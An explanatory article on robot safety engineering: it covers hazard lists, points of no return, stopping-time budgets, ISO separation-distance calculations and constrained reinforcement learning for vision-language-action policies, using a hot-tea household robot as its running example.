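# Anticipating irreversible failures in deployed robots

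## Why a robot's mistakes cannot be rolled back

An irreversible failure is a physical outcome that no later action can undo, such as an injury, a cut or a short circuit. A robot arm that sorts used batteries for recycling can cause one while doing what its operator asked. For example, the arm might carry a metal can past a battery that still holds charge. The can is harmless near one terminal, but if it comes close enough to both at once, it bridges them. Current then rushes through the metal, and the cell may overheat or catch fire before anyone reaches the stop button. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) simulated this hazard in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*. The can touched both terminals in four of 192 runs with the terminals at the height where the arm carries its load.

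The arm's path comes from a *policy*, a learned program that turns sensor readings, and often an instruction, into the robot's next action. One run of a policy from the start of a task to its end is a *rollout*. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a large policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs motor commands. Google DeepMind's VLAs can already control a whole humanoid robot. The Robot Report, a trade publication, gives the example of a user who tells one to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf." Because no engineer programs the movements for such a task, nobody has a list of the ones the robot might make.

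### Software safeguards and their physical counterparts

Software agents, the AI systems that write code or operate a computer, also make mistakes, but their developers have good ways of limiting the damage. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit much of the success of coding agents to infrastructure that programmers had built over decades for other purposes, but very little of it carries over to robots.

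A sandbox is an isolated copy of a computer system in which an agent can delete files or crash a server without harming anything that matters. The copy can be exact because the original is data. A robot's nearest equivalent is a physics simulator, which only approximates friction, light and the response of a motor. A policy that does well in simulation may depend on idealised sensors, simplified lighting or motor behaviour that the real machine cannot reproduce. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) traces this problem through the stages of a robot's development.

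Many programs also have a dry-run mode, which prints what a command would change without changing it. Robots can attempt something similar with a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what the sensors would show after a given action. But Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that world models struggle to predict what they have not seen. Developers mostly collect recordings of robots succeeding, so the preview is least reliable just before an unusual accident. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude that a single check before execution is not enough, because a small difference in an object's pose, material or contact with its surroundings can turn a safe action into a hazardous one.

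An approval step makes the agent wait until a person has confirmed a risky action. A program can wait overnight without losing anything, but a robot's surroundings keep changing while the person reads. A child may walk in, or the arm's grip on a hot pan may weaken. A person can sensibly approve an instruction, but a VLA issues motor commands faster than anyone could read them, so the approval covers the errand and not the individual movements. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Berkeley, extends the point to automatic checks. Passing one shows only that the action met the rule as encoded, on the evidence available at that moment.

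Logs are less informative for robots than for software. When a software command finishes, it returns an exit code, a number that marks success or failure. Wang and colleagues point out that a vision-language-action model (VLA) produces a continuous stream of motion with no built-in signal that the job is done. After the gripper closes, the robot has to work out from its sensors whether it is holding the cup, the rim or nothing. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the company's robot reasoning model finds the right moment in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and a mean error of 0.96 seconds. That is good performance, but pouring for nearly a second too long can still cause a spill.

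A log built from such estimates can mislead whatever relies on it later. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Later, someone asks the robot to wipe a light-coloured chair. A log entry of "cleaned" shows only that the rinsing step took place, and there may still be paint in the cloth's folds.

Rollback restores an earlier state from a backup, and the physical world has no general equivalent. Most of what a coding agent does to a file can be undone within seconds, although some software mistakes are also permanent, such as sending an email or leaking a password. Cancelling a robot's task does not reverse what the robot has already done, and it can create a new problem. For example, a robot that abandons an errand while holding a full container still has to put the container down somewhere safe.

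The loss of rollback also changes the arithmetic of trying again. Wang and colleagues defend their own system, Thea, with a simple model. If a task has *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, an uncorrected run succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. For *p* = 0.85 and ten steps, that is about 20%. Now add an evaluator that classifies each attempt correctly with probability α, and allow up to *k* attempts per step. The chance that a step truly succeeds becomes

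s = pα(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r), where r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

and *r* is the chance that an attempt leads to a retry. With five attempts per step, the ten-step task now succeeds about 82% of the time if the evaluator is right nine times in ten, and 99.9% of the time if it is always right.

In the model, every retry has the same odds of success. That is reasonable after a missed grasp but wrong after the robot breaks a glass. Suppose, for illustration, that one failed attempt in twenty breaks something for good, and that the evaluator is perfect. A robot that gives up at its first failure then finishes 20% of ten-step jobs and breaks something in about 4%. A robot that retries finishes 92% but breaks something in about 8%, because it keeps working for longer. Most people would accept that trade if the robot might break a mug, but not if it might injure somebody's hand.

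### Failing at the task and doing harm

A *task failure* occurs when a robot does not complete its task, whether or not anything is harmed. For example, a gripper might close on air beside a cup, or a robot might repeatedly try and fail to close a box. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* describes the second behavior in policies working outside their training conditions. Both failures leave the robot's surroundings as they were.

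Irreversible failures can look ordinary. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) describes a household robot carrying a bowl of hot soup past furniture and people, where a minor misstep can scald someone. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The cord pulls the pitcher off the table, but a collision check detects no problem because the arm never touches the pitcher.

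The two kinds of failure overlap less than one might expect. A robot can move a box to the right place but knock over a vase on the way. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a robot picks up a bag of chips as instructed but crushes them. Both runs would count as successes in a test that checked only where the box or the bag ended up. A robot that rightly refuses to pour near a toddler would score zero on the same test. The distinction matters whenever somebody treats a success rate as a measure of safety, because developers publish success rates most readily.

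### One control cycle

Tsai and colleagues' running example, a robot carrying a hot drink past a person or a dog, shows where something could intervene. If a VLA controls the robot, the cycle is roughly as follows.

1. The cameras photograph the room, and sensors in the joints measure the position of the arm.
2. The policy receives these readings together with the instruction, say "bring the tea to the sofa."
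3. The policy outputs a proposed action, such as moving the hand two centimetres forward with the wrist level.
4. A lower-level controller converts the proposal into commands for the motors, and the arm moves.
5. The arm, the tea and possibly the dog are now somewhere else. The sensors take new readings and the cycle starts again.

Older designs divide this work among separate programs for perception, planning and control. A VLA learns to map sensor readings to actions more directly, so engineers have fewer intermediate results to inspect.

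Before the first cycle, developers train the robot's policy by adjusting its internal parameters using demonstrations, trial and error, or both. This can include constrained training, which keeps a measure of unsafe behavior within a set limit. If the robot has learned to keep a cup upright near people, most cycles will need no correction. Once the robot is at work with fixed parameters, though, training can no longer change how it responds to a situation that training failed to cover.

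A *safety filter* can run between the third and fourth steps. It checks each proposed action at runtime and blocks or changes any that lead towards a failure. For the tea, it might reject any movement that tips the cup beyond a set angle. A *runtime monitor* works alongside the cycle. It scores how likely the current rollout is to fail and raises an alarm, but does not choose the action. Because it can use information from many cycles at once, it may detect a slowly slipping grip that no single movement would reveal.

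The *fallback* is what the robot does instead when the filter blocks an action or the monitor raises an alarm. If the robot is holding hot tea over a dog, setting the cup on a table is often better than freezing, the obvious choice.

A human supervisor can approve the instruction beforehand, stop the robot, or take over after an alarm. How much this helps depends on how early the request comes and how many other requests there are. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot that defers too readily can overwhelm its operators and add delay.

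All of these runtime measures depend on conditions that Tsai and colleagues state. The policy must be unable to bypass the safety mechanism, and the robot must still have enough information, time and control to do something safe. Information is perhaps the easiest to lose without noticing. If the cameras miss the dog, a filter that relies on the same cameras will miss it too, and it will approve a movement that is safe only in an empty room. Small errors can also grow from cycle to cycle. Ma and colleagues observe that the parts of a robot's software rarely pass their uncertainty on to one another, so an uncertain reading at the first step can lead to a motor command that is treated as certain.

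### What a 96% success rate means

Google DeepMind released a new VLA on 10 November 2026, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented as the company's most capable. The launch included a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in designated containers. One model kept track of the workflow while the new VLA moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time in the trial, which the partners call a proof of concept.

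That is a strong result for a humanoid in a working factory, but it still means one failure in 25 attempts. A robot that made 500 attempts in a shift would fail about 20 times. It would use its fallback behavior every day, so that behavior needs to be designed as carefully as the grasp.

The other 4% is hard to interpret. DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, the duration of the task or the pace of the line, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Two failures in 50 independent attempts would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, while 40 failures in 1,000 would narrow that range to between 3% and 5%. The interpretation also depends on what counts as one attempt. If the 96% success rate applies to each bracket, a container that needs ten brackets would be completed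 correctly only about two times in three.

The figure does not carry over to other work either. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) gives the same VLA's success rates as 93% for closing a toolbox lid, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for brushing rubbish into a dustpan. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line, but that was after several weeks of further training (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*).

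The 4% failure rate provides almost no information about harm. A failed attempt could be a bracket that slipped back into the bin, which delays the work by a few seconds, or a bracket that fell where somebody was about to step. The successful 96% could in principle include a run in which the arm brushed a worker and then placed the part correctly. To measure harm, the partners would have to record every contact with a person, every dropped part and every damaged part, in successful attempts as well as failed ones.

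## Listing the irreversible failures and working out the time to act

To prevent irreversible failures, a team first has to write down which ones its robot could cause. The usual tool is a hazard list, a table with one row for each way the robot could do harm. A useful list covers one robot doing one task at one site. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) explains in the introduction to ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for building robots into workplaces, that the sources of hazards are often unique to each application. For example, a handling job could involve a small hot metal bolt or a large box of paper tissues.

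An annex to the standard lists significant hazards, which a team can use as a starting point. The general method comes from another standard, ISO 12100. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 and found that the list of tasks to consider had grown from 10 to 22 and now runs from commissioning to disposal. A list for a household robot would include the tasks around the errand, such as filling the mug, handing it over and charging the robot while a visitor's child is in the room.

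Each row should record five things, starting with severity, which depends on who or what is in the way. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculated the impact energy of a soldering robot that their company, Neuromeka, had deployed in a factory. At reduced speed, one arm's impact energy was up to 0.295 joules, which is 60% of the limit they used for a hand but 2.7 times the limit for a face. The row should therefore name the body part the arm could hit, rather than say only "arm touches person".

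The next entry is whether anyone can repair the result, followed by the earliest sign that the robot's own sensors can detect. A weakening grip counts only if the fingers can detect slip. The *point of no return* is the moment after which no action available to the robot can prevent the failure. It usually comes before the harm. Engineers can sometimes calculate it, but an estimate from video and known stopping times is enough for a first list. The *lead time* is the time between an alarm and the point of no return. The final entry is who or what can still act, which might be the robot, a person nearby or a simple object such as a lid.

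Kim and colleagues published a similar table for their soldering robot, listing eight production problems with a detection method and recovery time for each. The robot retries a failed cable insertion on its own, while a jammed solder feeder stops production for about 310 seconds. In stress tests, detection was weakest for failed solder joints, at 78%. An operator can fix all of these problems, so the table doesn't need to include a point of no return, but a list of possible injuries does.

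### Which failures can be repaired

Robots often fail in ways that another attempt can fix. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, collected 2,178 such situations by running learned policies in LIBERO, a simulated test for robot arms, and saving the states in which they went wrong. Let G(s) equal 1 if the state *s* of the world satisfies the instruction, and 0 if it does not. A state *s*₁ is then a recoverable failure if

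G(s₁) = 0, and some further sequence of actions leads to a final state s₂ with G(s₂) = 1.

The robot's existing plan must also have stopped working, so that ordinary variation does not count as failure. Liu and colleagues sort recoveries into four levels of difficulty:

1. repeating an action, such as a missed grasp;
2. adapting the action to an object that has moved slightly;
3. restoring an object the task needs, such as a displaced bowl;
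4. clearing away something else that now blocks the task.

This definition needs one change before it can go into a hazard list, because G covers only the instruction. If a robot spills tea on somebody's arm and then delivers a second cup, G = 1 and the robot counts as having recovered. A team can fix this by using a stricter goal, G*, which equals 1 only if the task is done and everything else worth protecting is in an acceptable state. Wiping up a puddle can bring G* back to 1, but nothing the robot does after a burn can, so the burn is irreversible.

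The definition also requires only that a recovery exist, and the robot may be unable to carry it out. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the policies that Liu and colleagues tested, completes 97.6% of one group of LIBERO tasks from a normal start but only 15.6% from the failure states. In the largest group of tasks, none of the six policies recovered even once at the hardest level. These results come from simulated arms, but the gap is large enough that any failure labelled "repairable" should always be listed with whoever will repair it.

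Retrying can also make a failure worse. Liu and colleagues observed that policies without recovery skills tend to repeat the failed action, often with more severe consequences each time. If a failed grasp slides a bowl towards the edge of a table, the robot can still recover, but another failed grasp may push the bowl off. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, treats recoverability as separate from robustness, because coping with a failure takes different mechanisms from avoiding one.

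### The list for a robot carrying hot tea

Suppose a home robot carries a mug of freshly made tea from the kitchen to the sofa, in a flat with a toddler and a dog. The entries below are illustrative, and a real team would replace them with observations of its own robot and rooms.

| Failure | Severity | Repairable? | Earliest observable sign | Point of no return | Who or what can still act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
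| Tea spills on a person | Burn, worst for a small child | No | Someone's path crosses the robot's | The robot can no longer stop or turn without spilling | The robot before this point; afterwards only the person, by stepping back |
| Mug slips out of the hand | Burn, broken mug | No | Fingers feel the mug slide | Tightening the grip would come too late | The grip controller; a lid limits the spill |
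| Robot falls on someone | Fracture, burn | No | A foot catches on the rug | No further step can restore balance | The balance controller |
| Tea runs into a power strip | Short circuit, possibly fire | No | A power strip lies beside the route | The tea leaves the mug | The robot, by taking another route; a circuit breaker |
| Someone slips on spilled tea | Fracture | The puddle is, the injury is not | The level in the mug drops | Somebody steps on the wet patch | Anyone who can wipe the floor or warn others |
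| Toddler pulls the mug off the table later | Severe burn | No | The table is low and the toddler is at home | The robot leaves the mug unattended | An adult in the room |
| Gripper misses the mug | Short delay | Yes, by the robot | Fingers close on air | None | The robot |

Some rows need more monitoring than others. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ties the need for real-time detection to three factors: the stakes, the reversibility of the action, and the system's affordances (what its design enables it to do). The guidance is about software agents, but it also applies to the tea example. A missed grasp needs only a log entry, while a possible burn justifies a check before each movement and continuous monitoring during the trip. Partnership on AI also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent itself, so it makes sense to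 concentrate it on the irreversible rows.

Affordances are often the easiest of the three to change. A lid that seals makes several of the listed failures much less likely, and so does a rule that the robot carries no hot drinks while the toddler is awake.

For each remaining row, the team compares the time from the earliest sign of failure to the point of no return with the time the robot needs to act. If the robot needs longer than it has, no alarm will help, however accurate it is. A mug dropped from one metre reaches the floor in about 0.45 seconds, so a system that needs a full second to respond cannot catch it and has to prevent the drop.

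### The time budget

A robot's response has four parts: sensing the danger, computing what the readings mean, deciding what to do, and stopping or moving away. The total is

T = t_sense + t_compute + t_decide + t_stop.

For irreversible failures, the team should add up the worst-case time for each part of the response, because an average hides the slow responses that let accidents happen.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Siemens, gives such a budget for a two-legged robot moving small cubes beside a conveyor. A curtain of light beams guards the open side of the workspace and takes 11 milliseconds to register a person. The input electronics add up to 10 milliseconds, the safety controller up to 40, the wireless link usually up to 39 and the robot's receiver up to 20. The robot then takes between 0.3 and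 1.0 seconds to come to a balanced standstill. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it spent stopping. However, the wireless link can take up to 192 milliseconds before the system treats it as lost, which would bring the total to almost 1.3 seconds. Somebody walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about two metres in that time, and the workspace is three metres long.

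Computing accounts for more of the delay when cameras and neural networks replace the light curtain. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods...*, measured the delay by having the robot's controller flash a light bulb in view of the camera and timing how long the arm took to slow down. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had captured an image, because the system had to finish processing that image before starting on the next and so ran most of the steps twice. A team that times only one pass through its software will underestimate the worst case by nearly half.

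Learned policies can also add a delay. Many output a *chunk*, a series of actions that the robot carries out before the policy processes new camera images. At 20 actions per second, a chunk of 32 lasts 1.6 seconds. Liu and colleagues found that recovery became less successful as they lengthened the chunks from 4 actions to 32. A separate monitor that can interrupt a chunk avoids most of this delay.

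If a person makes the decision, that step can easily take longer than all the electronics. *Roboclock* (2026), a benchmark of how well robots handle time, cites measured averages of 0.2 to 0.9 seconds for pressing an emergency stop when the hand is already near the button. A parent in the next room would take far longer.

### From time to distance

For a moving robot and an approaching person, engineers convert the time budget into a *protective separation distance*, the shortest distance they may allow between a person and any dangerous moving part. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give it as

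S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

where

- S_p is the protective separation distance;
- S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops, or v_h × (T_r + T_s) at a constant speed v_h;
- S_r is how far the robot moves during its reaction time, or v_r × T_r at a constant speed v_r;
- S_s is how far the robot moves while stopping;
- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it;
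- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position;
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

The reaction time T_r covers sensing, computing and deciding, and T_s is the stopping time. ISO has since moved most of the specification into ISO 10218-2:2025, and Annex L covers this distance. The new edition refined the calculation, so a team that intends to claim compliance should work from the annex itself.

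Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at 1.0. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds, travelling 0.15 metres as it brakes. The three allowances, C, Z_d and Z_r, add up to 0.2 metres.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's movement while reacting | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
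| Robot's movement while stopping | given | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | given | 0.20 m |
| Protective separation distance | | 1.09 m |

Now suppose the team adds a monitor that takes half a second to raise its alarm. Both the person and the robot keep moving during that time, so the clear distance the robot needs grows by (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.5 = 1.3 metres, to 2.39 metres. A robot that needs this much space could hardly work in an ordinary kitchen.

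Slowing the robot down does not make up for a slow monitor. At half the speed and with the same braking force, the original robot needs only 0.69 metres. With the slow monitor, even a robot that barely moves needs 1.16 metres, because the person still walks for 0.6 seconds before the robot reacts. That is more than the original robot needed at full speed. A slow monitor may still be useful for hazards that develop over several seconds, but a faster mechanism has to handle people walking up to the robot.

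Long separation distances also reduce productivity. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the Fraunhofer institute for manufacturing in Stuttgart studied two working factory cells. A large zone lets the robot move fast, but passers-by keep stopping it. Shrinking the zone avoids those stops but requires the robot to move more slowly or brake harder. After using a camera to record where people walked, the researchers proposed cutting the distance in one cell from 1.744 metres to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. They used the camera only to choose the zone, and the certified laser scanner still stopped the robot, so a camera error could not make the cell less safe.

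### Checking the constants

The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second is up to date. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, uses the same value with the October 2025 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safety sensors. Hands move faster than walking bodies, so Bricher and Müller switch to 2.0 metres per second for distances below half a metre. Kim and colleagues use 2.0 throughout, which would raise the result in the example above from 1.09 to 1.25 metres.

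The 0.2 metres of allowances is harder to defend. DGUV considers a 3D camera mounted above a robot. If the camera reliably detects objects 55 millimetres across, it will detect an arm from about the elbow, and the allowances come to 0.49 metres. If it reliably detects only objects of 70 millimetres or more, it may miss the arm altogether, so the team has to allow for a full arm's reach and the allowances rise to 0.97 metres. With these values, the distance in the example becomes 1.38 metres for the first camera and 1.86 metres for the second, so a slightly better camera can shorten it by almost half a metre.

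At the other extreme, Kim and colleagues assume that their light soldering arm stops within 0.01 seconds. With their values, the distance is just under 0.6 metres for an arm moving at 1.0 metre per second. A team cannot use that distance for a heavier robot unless that robot stops as quickly.

None of these constants was chosen for a home. The ISO 10218 series covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so the people near the robot are working adults. Hartmann and colleagues list domestic consumer products among its exclusions. The public text of ISO/TS 15066 has a similar limit, although ISO adds that the principles can be useful in other areas of robotics. A team building a household robot can keep the formula but should measure its own speeds. If a child runs at 3 metres per second, the distance in the example becomes 1.65 metres.

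### Hazards that the distance does not cover

A robot carrying hot tea can cause an accident by stopping suddenly, but the formula assumes that a stopped robot is safe. Braking from 1.0 metre per second in 0.3 seconds tilts the surface of the tea by about 19 degrees. In a mug eight centimetres wide, the tea rises about 1.4 centimetres at the front, and sloshing can take it higher. A nearly full mug would spill towards the person the robot stopped to avoid hitting.

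Gentler braking prevents the spill but takes longer. If the robot slows by 1 metre per second each second, it needs one second and half a metre to stop, and the separation distance grows to 2.56 metres. Carrying the tea at 0.3 metres per second with the same braking reduces the separation distance to about 0.92 metres. For this task, a low speed limit probably helps more than a powerful brake.

A dropped load keeps moving after the robot stops. If the hand lets go of a mug one metre above the floor while moving at 1.0 metre per second, the mug lands about 0.45 metres further on, three times as far as the arm travels while braking, and the tea splashes further. A team can extend the zone to cover the load's path, but it must first list the drop as a hazard.

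Two-legged robots add the risk of falling. Cutting the power is the standard way to make a factory arm safe, but Ding and colleagues point out that a walking robot without power falls over. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which depends on working software. Even a controlled stop can go wrong if it is too abrupt or comes while one foot is in the air. Ding and colleagues interrupted the wireless link or the safety controller twelve times, and the robot stayed upright each time, but twelve successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in five. A toppling robot 1.3 metres tall can also reach further than the 1.09 metres in the example.

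Some harm appears long after the robot has finished its task. Sinha and colleagues observe that the delay between an unsafe act and its effect tends to be longer when the hazard depends on what objects are and how people use them. One of their examples is a blanket left on a space heater. The robot is a safe distance from everyone when it puts the blanket down, but a fire may start hours later.

The toddler and the mug follow the same pattern. The robot's last chance to prevent the burn comes when it lets go of the mug and drives away, although an adult can still step in until the child reaches the table. For hazards like these, the team should place the check just before the robot lets go, when it can still choose a higher shelf or wait for an adult to take the mug.

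## What training under constraints can settle before deployment

A team can deal with some of the failures on its hazard list before the robot starts work by training the policy to avoid them. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides defences into those that act during training and those that act while the robot is running. The better the training works, the fewer failures are left for the runtime defences to handle.

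Most VLAs first learn by imitation. Developers record people steering a robot through tasks, then adjust the policy until its actions match the recordings. This process does not distinguish harmless mistakes from serious ones, and leaving collisions out of the recordings does not teach the policy to avoid them. In *SafeDojo* (2026), researchers at Peking University and other institutions fine-tuned a VLA only on collision-free demonstrations. In simulated tests with an obstacle near the target object, the arm still hit the obstacle in 36% of runs.

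In constrained training, unlike in imitation, the robot practises, usually in simulation, and receives a reward for progress and a separate score for harm. The algorithm then looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the harm score within a set limit.

### The budget and its price

The standard formulation is a *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of steps in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. At each step *t* of a rollout, the robot receives a reward r_t and a cost c_t. If R and C are the totals over the whole rollout, the aim is to find the policy that

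maximises E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E is the average over many rollouts and d is the budget. Some versions give later steps less weight.

Learning algorithms are good at maximising a single number but cannot easily handle a side condition. The usual solution is to put a price on cost. The price, λ, is a *Lagrange multiplier*, and it changes during training:

1. The robot carries out a batch of rollouts with its current policy.
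2. The algorithm compares the average cost of the batch with the budget and sets λ ← max(0, λ + α × (average cost − d)), where α is a small step size.
3. It adjusts the policy to increase R − λC, the reward minus the priced cost.
4. The cycle repeats with the new policy and the new price.

When the policy exceeds its risk limit, the penalty for risk rises and the next adjustment favours caution. The penalty falls if the policy stays under the limit, so the policy can take more risk for more reward.

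Suppose the tea robot can choose between two routes to the sofa. The short one passes the dog and has a reward of 1.0 and an average cost of 0.30. The long one has a reward of 0.8 and an average cost of 0.05. The short route scores higher when λ is below 0.8, the two are equal at 0.8, and the long route scores higher above that. If the budget is 0.10, the best policy still takes the short route past the dog on one trip in five, which meets the budget exactly because 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10.

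### What an average permits

Suppose a constraint limits average cost to 0.01 per rollout. One robot scrapes the table slightly on every rollout, at a cost of 0.01 each time. Another works perfectly for 99 rollouts and seriously injures somebody on the hundredth, at a cost of 1. Both have an average cost of 0.01, so they count as equally safe under the constraint.

Developers can assign injuries a much higher cost. At 1,000 per injury, the second robot averages 10 per run, which is far over budget, and only a robot that injures somebody less than once in 100,000 runs would pass. But the algorithm has to learn the injury rate from its rollouts. If one run in a hundred causes an injury, a batch of 16 contains no injuries 85% of the time, and after each of those batches the algorithm lowers the weight it gives to harm. If the rate is one in 100,000, almost every batch contains no injuries.

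The multiplier also does not guarantee that the finished policy meets its budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained a standard constrained learner to drive a simulated car with a cost budget of 25 per drive. In the setting with the densest traffic and the largest map, the trained policy exceeded the budget in 39.2% of test drives and exceeded four times the budget in 31.6%. Those worst drives alone put the average cost per drive above 31, which is also over the budget.

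### Budgets applied to VLAs

SafeVLA, which Borong Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this method to a VLA. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) tested it again alongside the same kind of model fine-tuned without a constraint, using 200 simulated runs per task. A run counted as a success only if the robot reached its goal without a safety violation. When a mobile robot had to navigate a home, SafeVLA cut the average cost from 13.2 to 1.82 and raised success from 45% to 59%. When the robot also had to fetch an object, the cost fell less, from 14.1 to 8.98, and success rose from 15% to 34%.

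Tayal and Nambi then changed the colours and lighting but kept the shapes in the scene the same. This is a mild case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. SafeVLA's cost in the home navigation task rose from 1.82 to 3.27, while its success rate fell only from 59% to 56%. For a second robot, which drove through a cluttered room, cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7 and the success rate fell from 34% to 30%. A team that tracked only success rates would hardly notice these increases in cost.

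A policy has to make mistakes to learn from them, which makes practising on a real robot a problem. *SafeDojo* moves the practice into a world model that generates video. The policy generates 16 ways of doing a task, and the world model predicts images of each one. One network scores the images for progress, and another estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. A Lagrange multiplier combines the two outputs, with a budget of 0.2. All the collision examples came from simulation. For the real robot, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

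On real robot arms, with a box standing in the way, the SafeDojo policy completed 38 of 50 attempts, 35 of them without touching the box. SafeVLA completed 20 and avoided the box in 18. WoVR is the most useful comparison because it also trains in a world model but has no safety cost. It completed 33 and touched the box in 22 of them. With ten attempts per task, the exact figures are uncertain, but such a large difference in contact between SafeDojo and WoVR is unlikely to be due to chance.

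SafeDojo's cost budget of 0.2 still allows collisions. The cost of a run is the average contact probability over its 16 riskiest steps, so an arm that is certain to touch an obstacle for only three steps has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19. On the task used for tuning, the finished policy had a predicted cost of 0.101, about half the budget, but it still hit the obstacle in 28% of runs. The contact labels also do not record force, so a light touch counts the same as a hard blow.

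The starting value of λ matters too, because training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, which gives λ little time to adjust. On the same task, 58% of runs succeeded without a collision when λ started at 0.2, compared with 26% when it started at 0.6.

### Scoring the worst moment

When costs are summed over a run, many small harms can outweigh one large one. Suppose a robot arm presses one centimetre into a curtain for ten steps in one run, and knocks six centimetres into a glass for a single step in another. The summed costs are 10 and 6, so the run with the glass looks safer.

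ShieldVLA scores the worst moment instead. Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin in state *s*, positive when the robot is safe and negative when it has broken a constraint. Leaving out a discount on later steps, the value of a state is

V(s) = the highest value, over all policies, of the minimum of ℓ along the rest of the rollout.

The run with the curtain now scores −1 and the run with the glass −6. V also turns negative once failure is unavoidable, even if it hasn't happened yet. If an arm is three centimetres from the glass but moving too fast to stop, ℓ is still +3, but V is already negative because every available action ends in contact.

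Training uses an estimate of V to switch between two objectives. In states where the estimate is well above zero, the policy learns only from the task reward. Elsewhere it learns only to return to safety. Tayal and Nambi compared this switch with an ordinary penalty based on the same estimate, using the robot in the cluttered room. The switch raised success from 33% to 54% and lowered the cost from 7.80 to 6.90, so most of the benefit was in completing the task.

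The margin comes from a vision-language model, which rates each image on qualities such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the room to manoeuvre. Replacing these ratings with a plain record of collisions made the robot more cautious. In the cluttered room, the cost dropped from 6.90 to 2.80, but success fell from 54% to 31%.

| Simulated task | SafeVLA: cost | ShieldVLA: cost | SafeVLA: success | ShieldVLA: success |
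|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating a home | 1.82 | 1.44 | 59% | 68% |
| Fetching an object in a home | 8.98 | 5.50 | 34% | 49% |
| Driving through a cluttered room | 14.6 | 6.90 | 34% | 54% |
| Reaching past an obstacle with an arm | 13.4 | 3.50 | 34% | 45% |

Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but the five results they list, which also include a simple car, average about 47%. ShieldVLA also performed better with the changed colours and lighting. Its cost fell to 0.77 in the home navigation task, although it rose to 10.7 in the cluttered room. All of these tests were in simulation.

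Scoring a rollout by its worst moment prevents many scrapes from obscuring a single blow, but the training rule still averages over what might happen next. If an action leads to a margin of +5 in 99 cases and −6 in the hundredth, the average is +4.89 and the action looks safe.

### Lower cost without foresight

A policy with a lower cost has not necessarily learned to anticipate harm. Tetteh and Fleming tested a version of the assumption that it has. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, to compare views of a simulated car with phrases such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". They added a score for good situations to the reward and used a score for dangerous ones in the update of λ.

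In the hardest driving setting, the share of drives that went over four times the budget fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, but in the easiest setting it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%, which is evidence against attributing the drop to foresight. Even in the hardest setting, 28.6% of the new policy's drives had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% for the ordinary constrained learner, so part of the improvement may have come from cars that did less.

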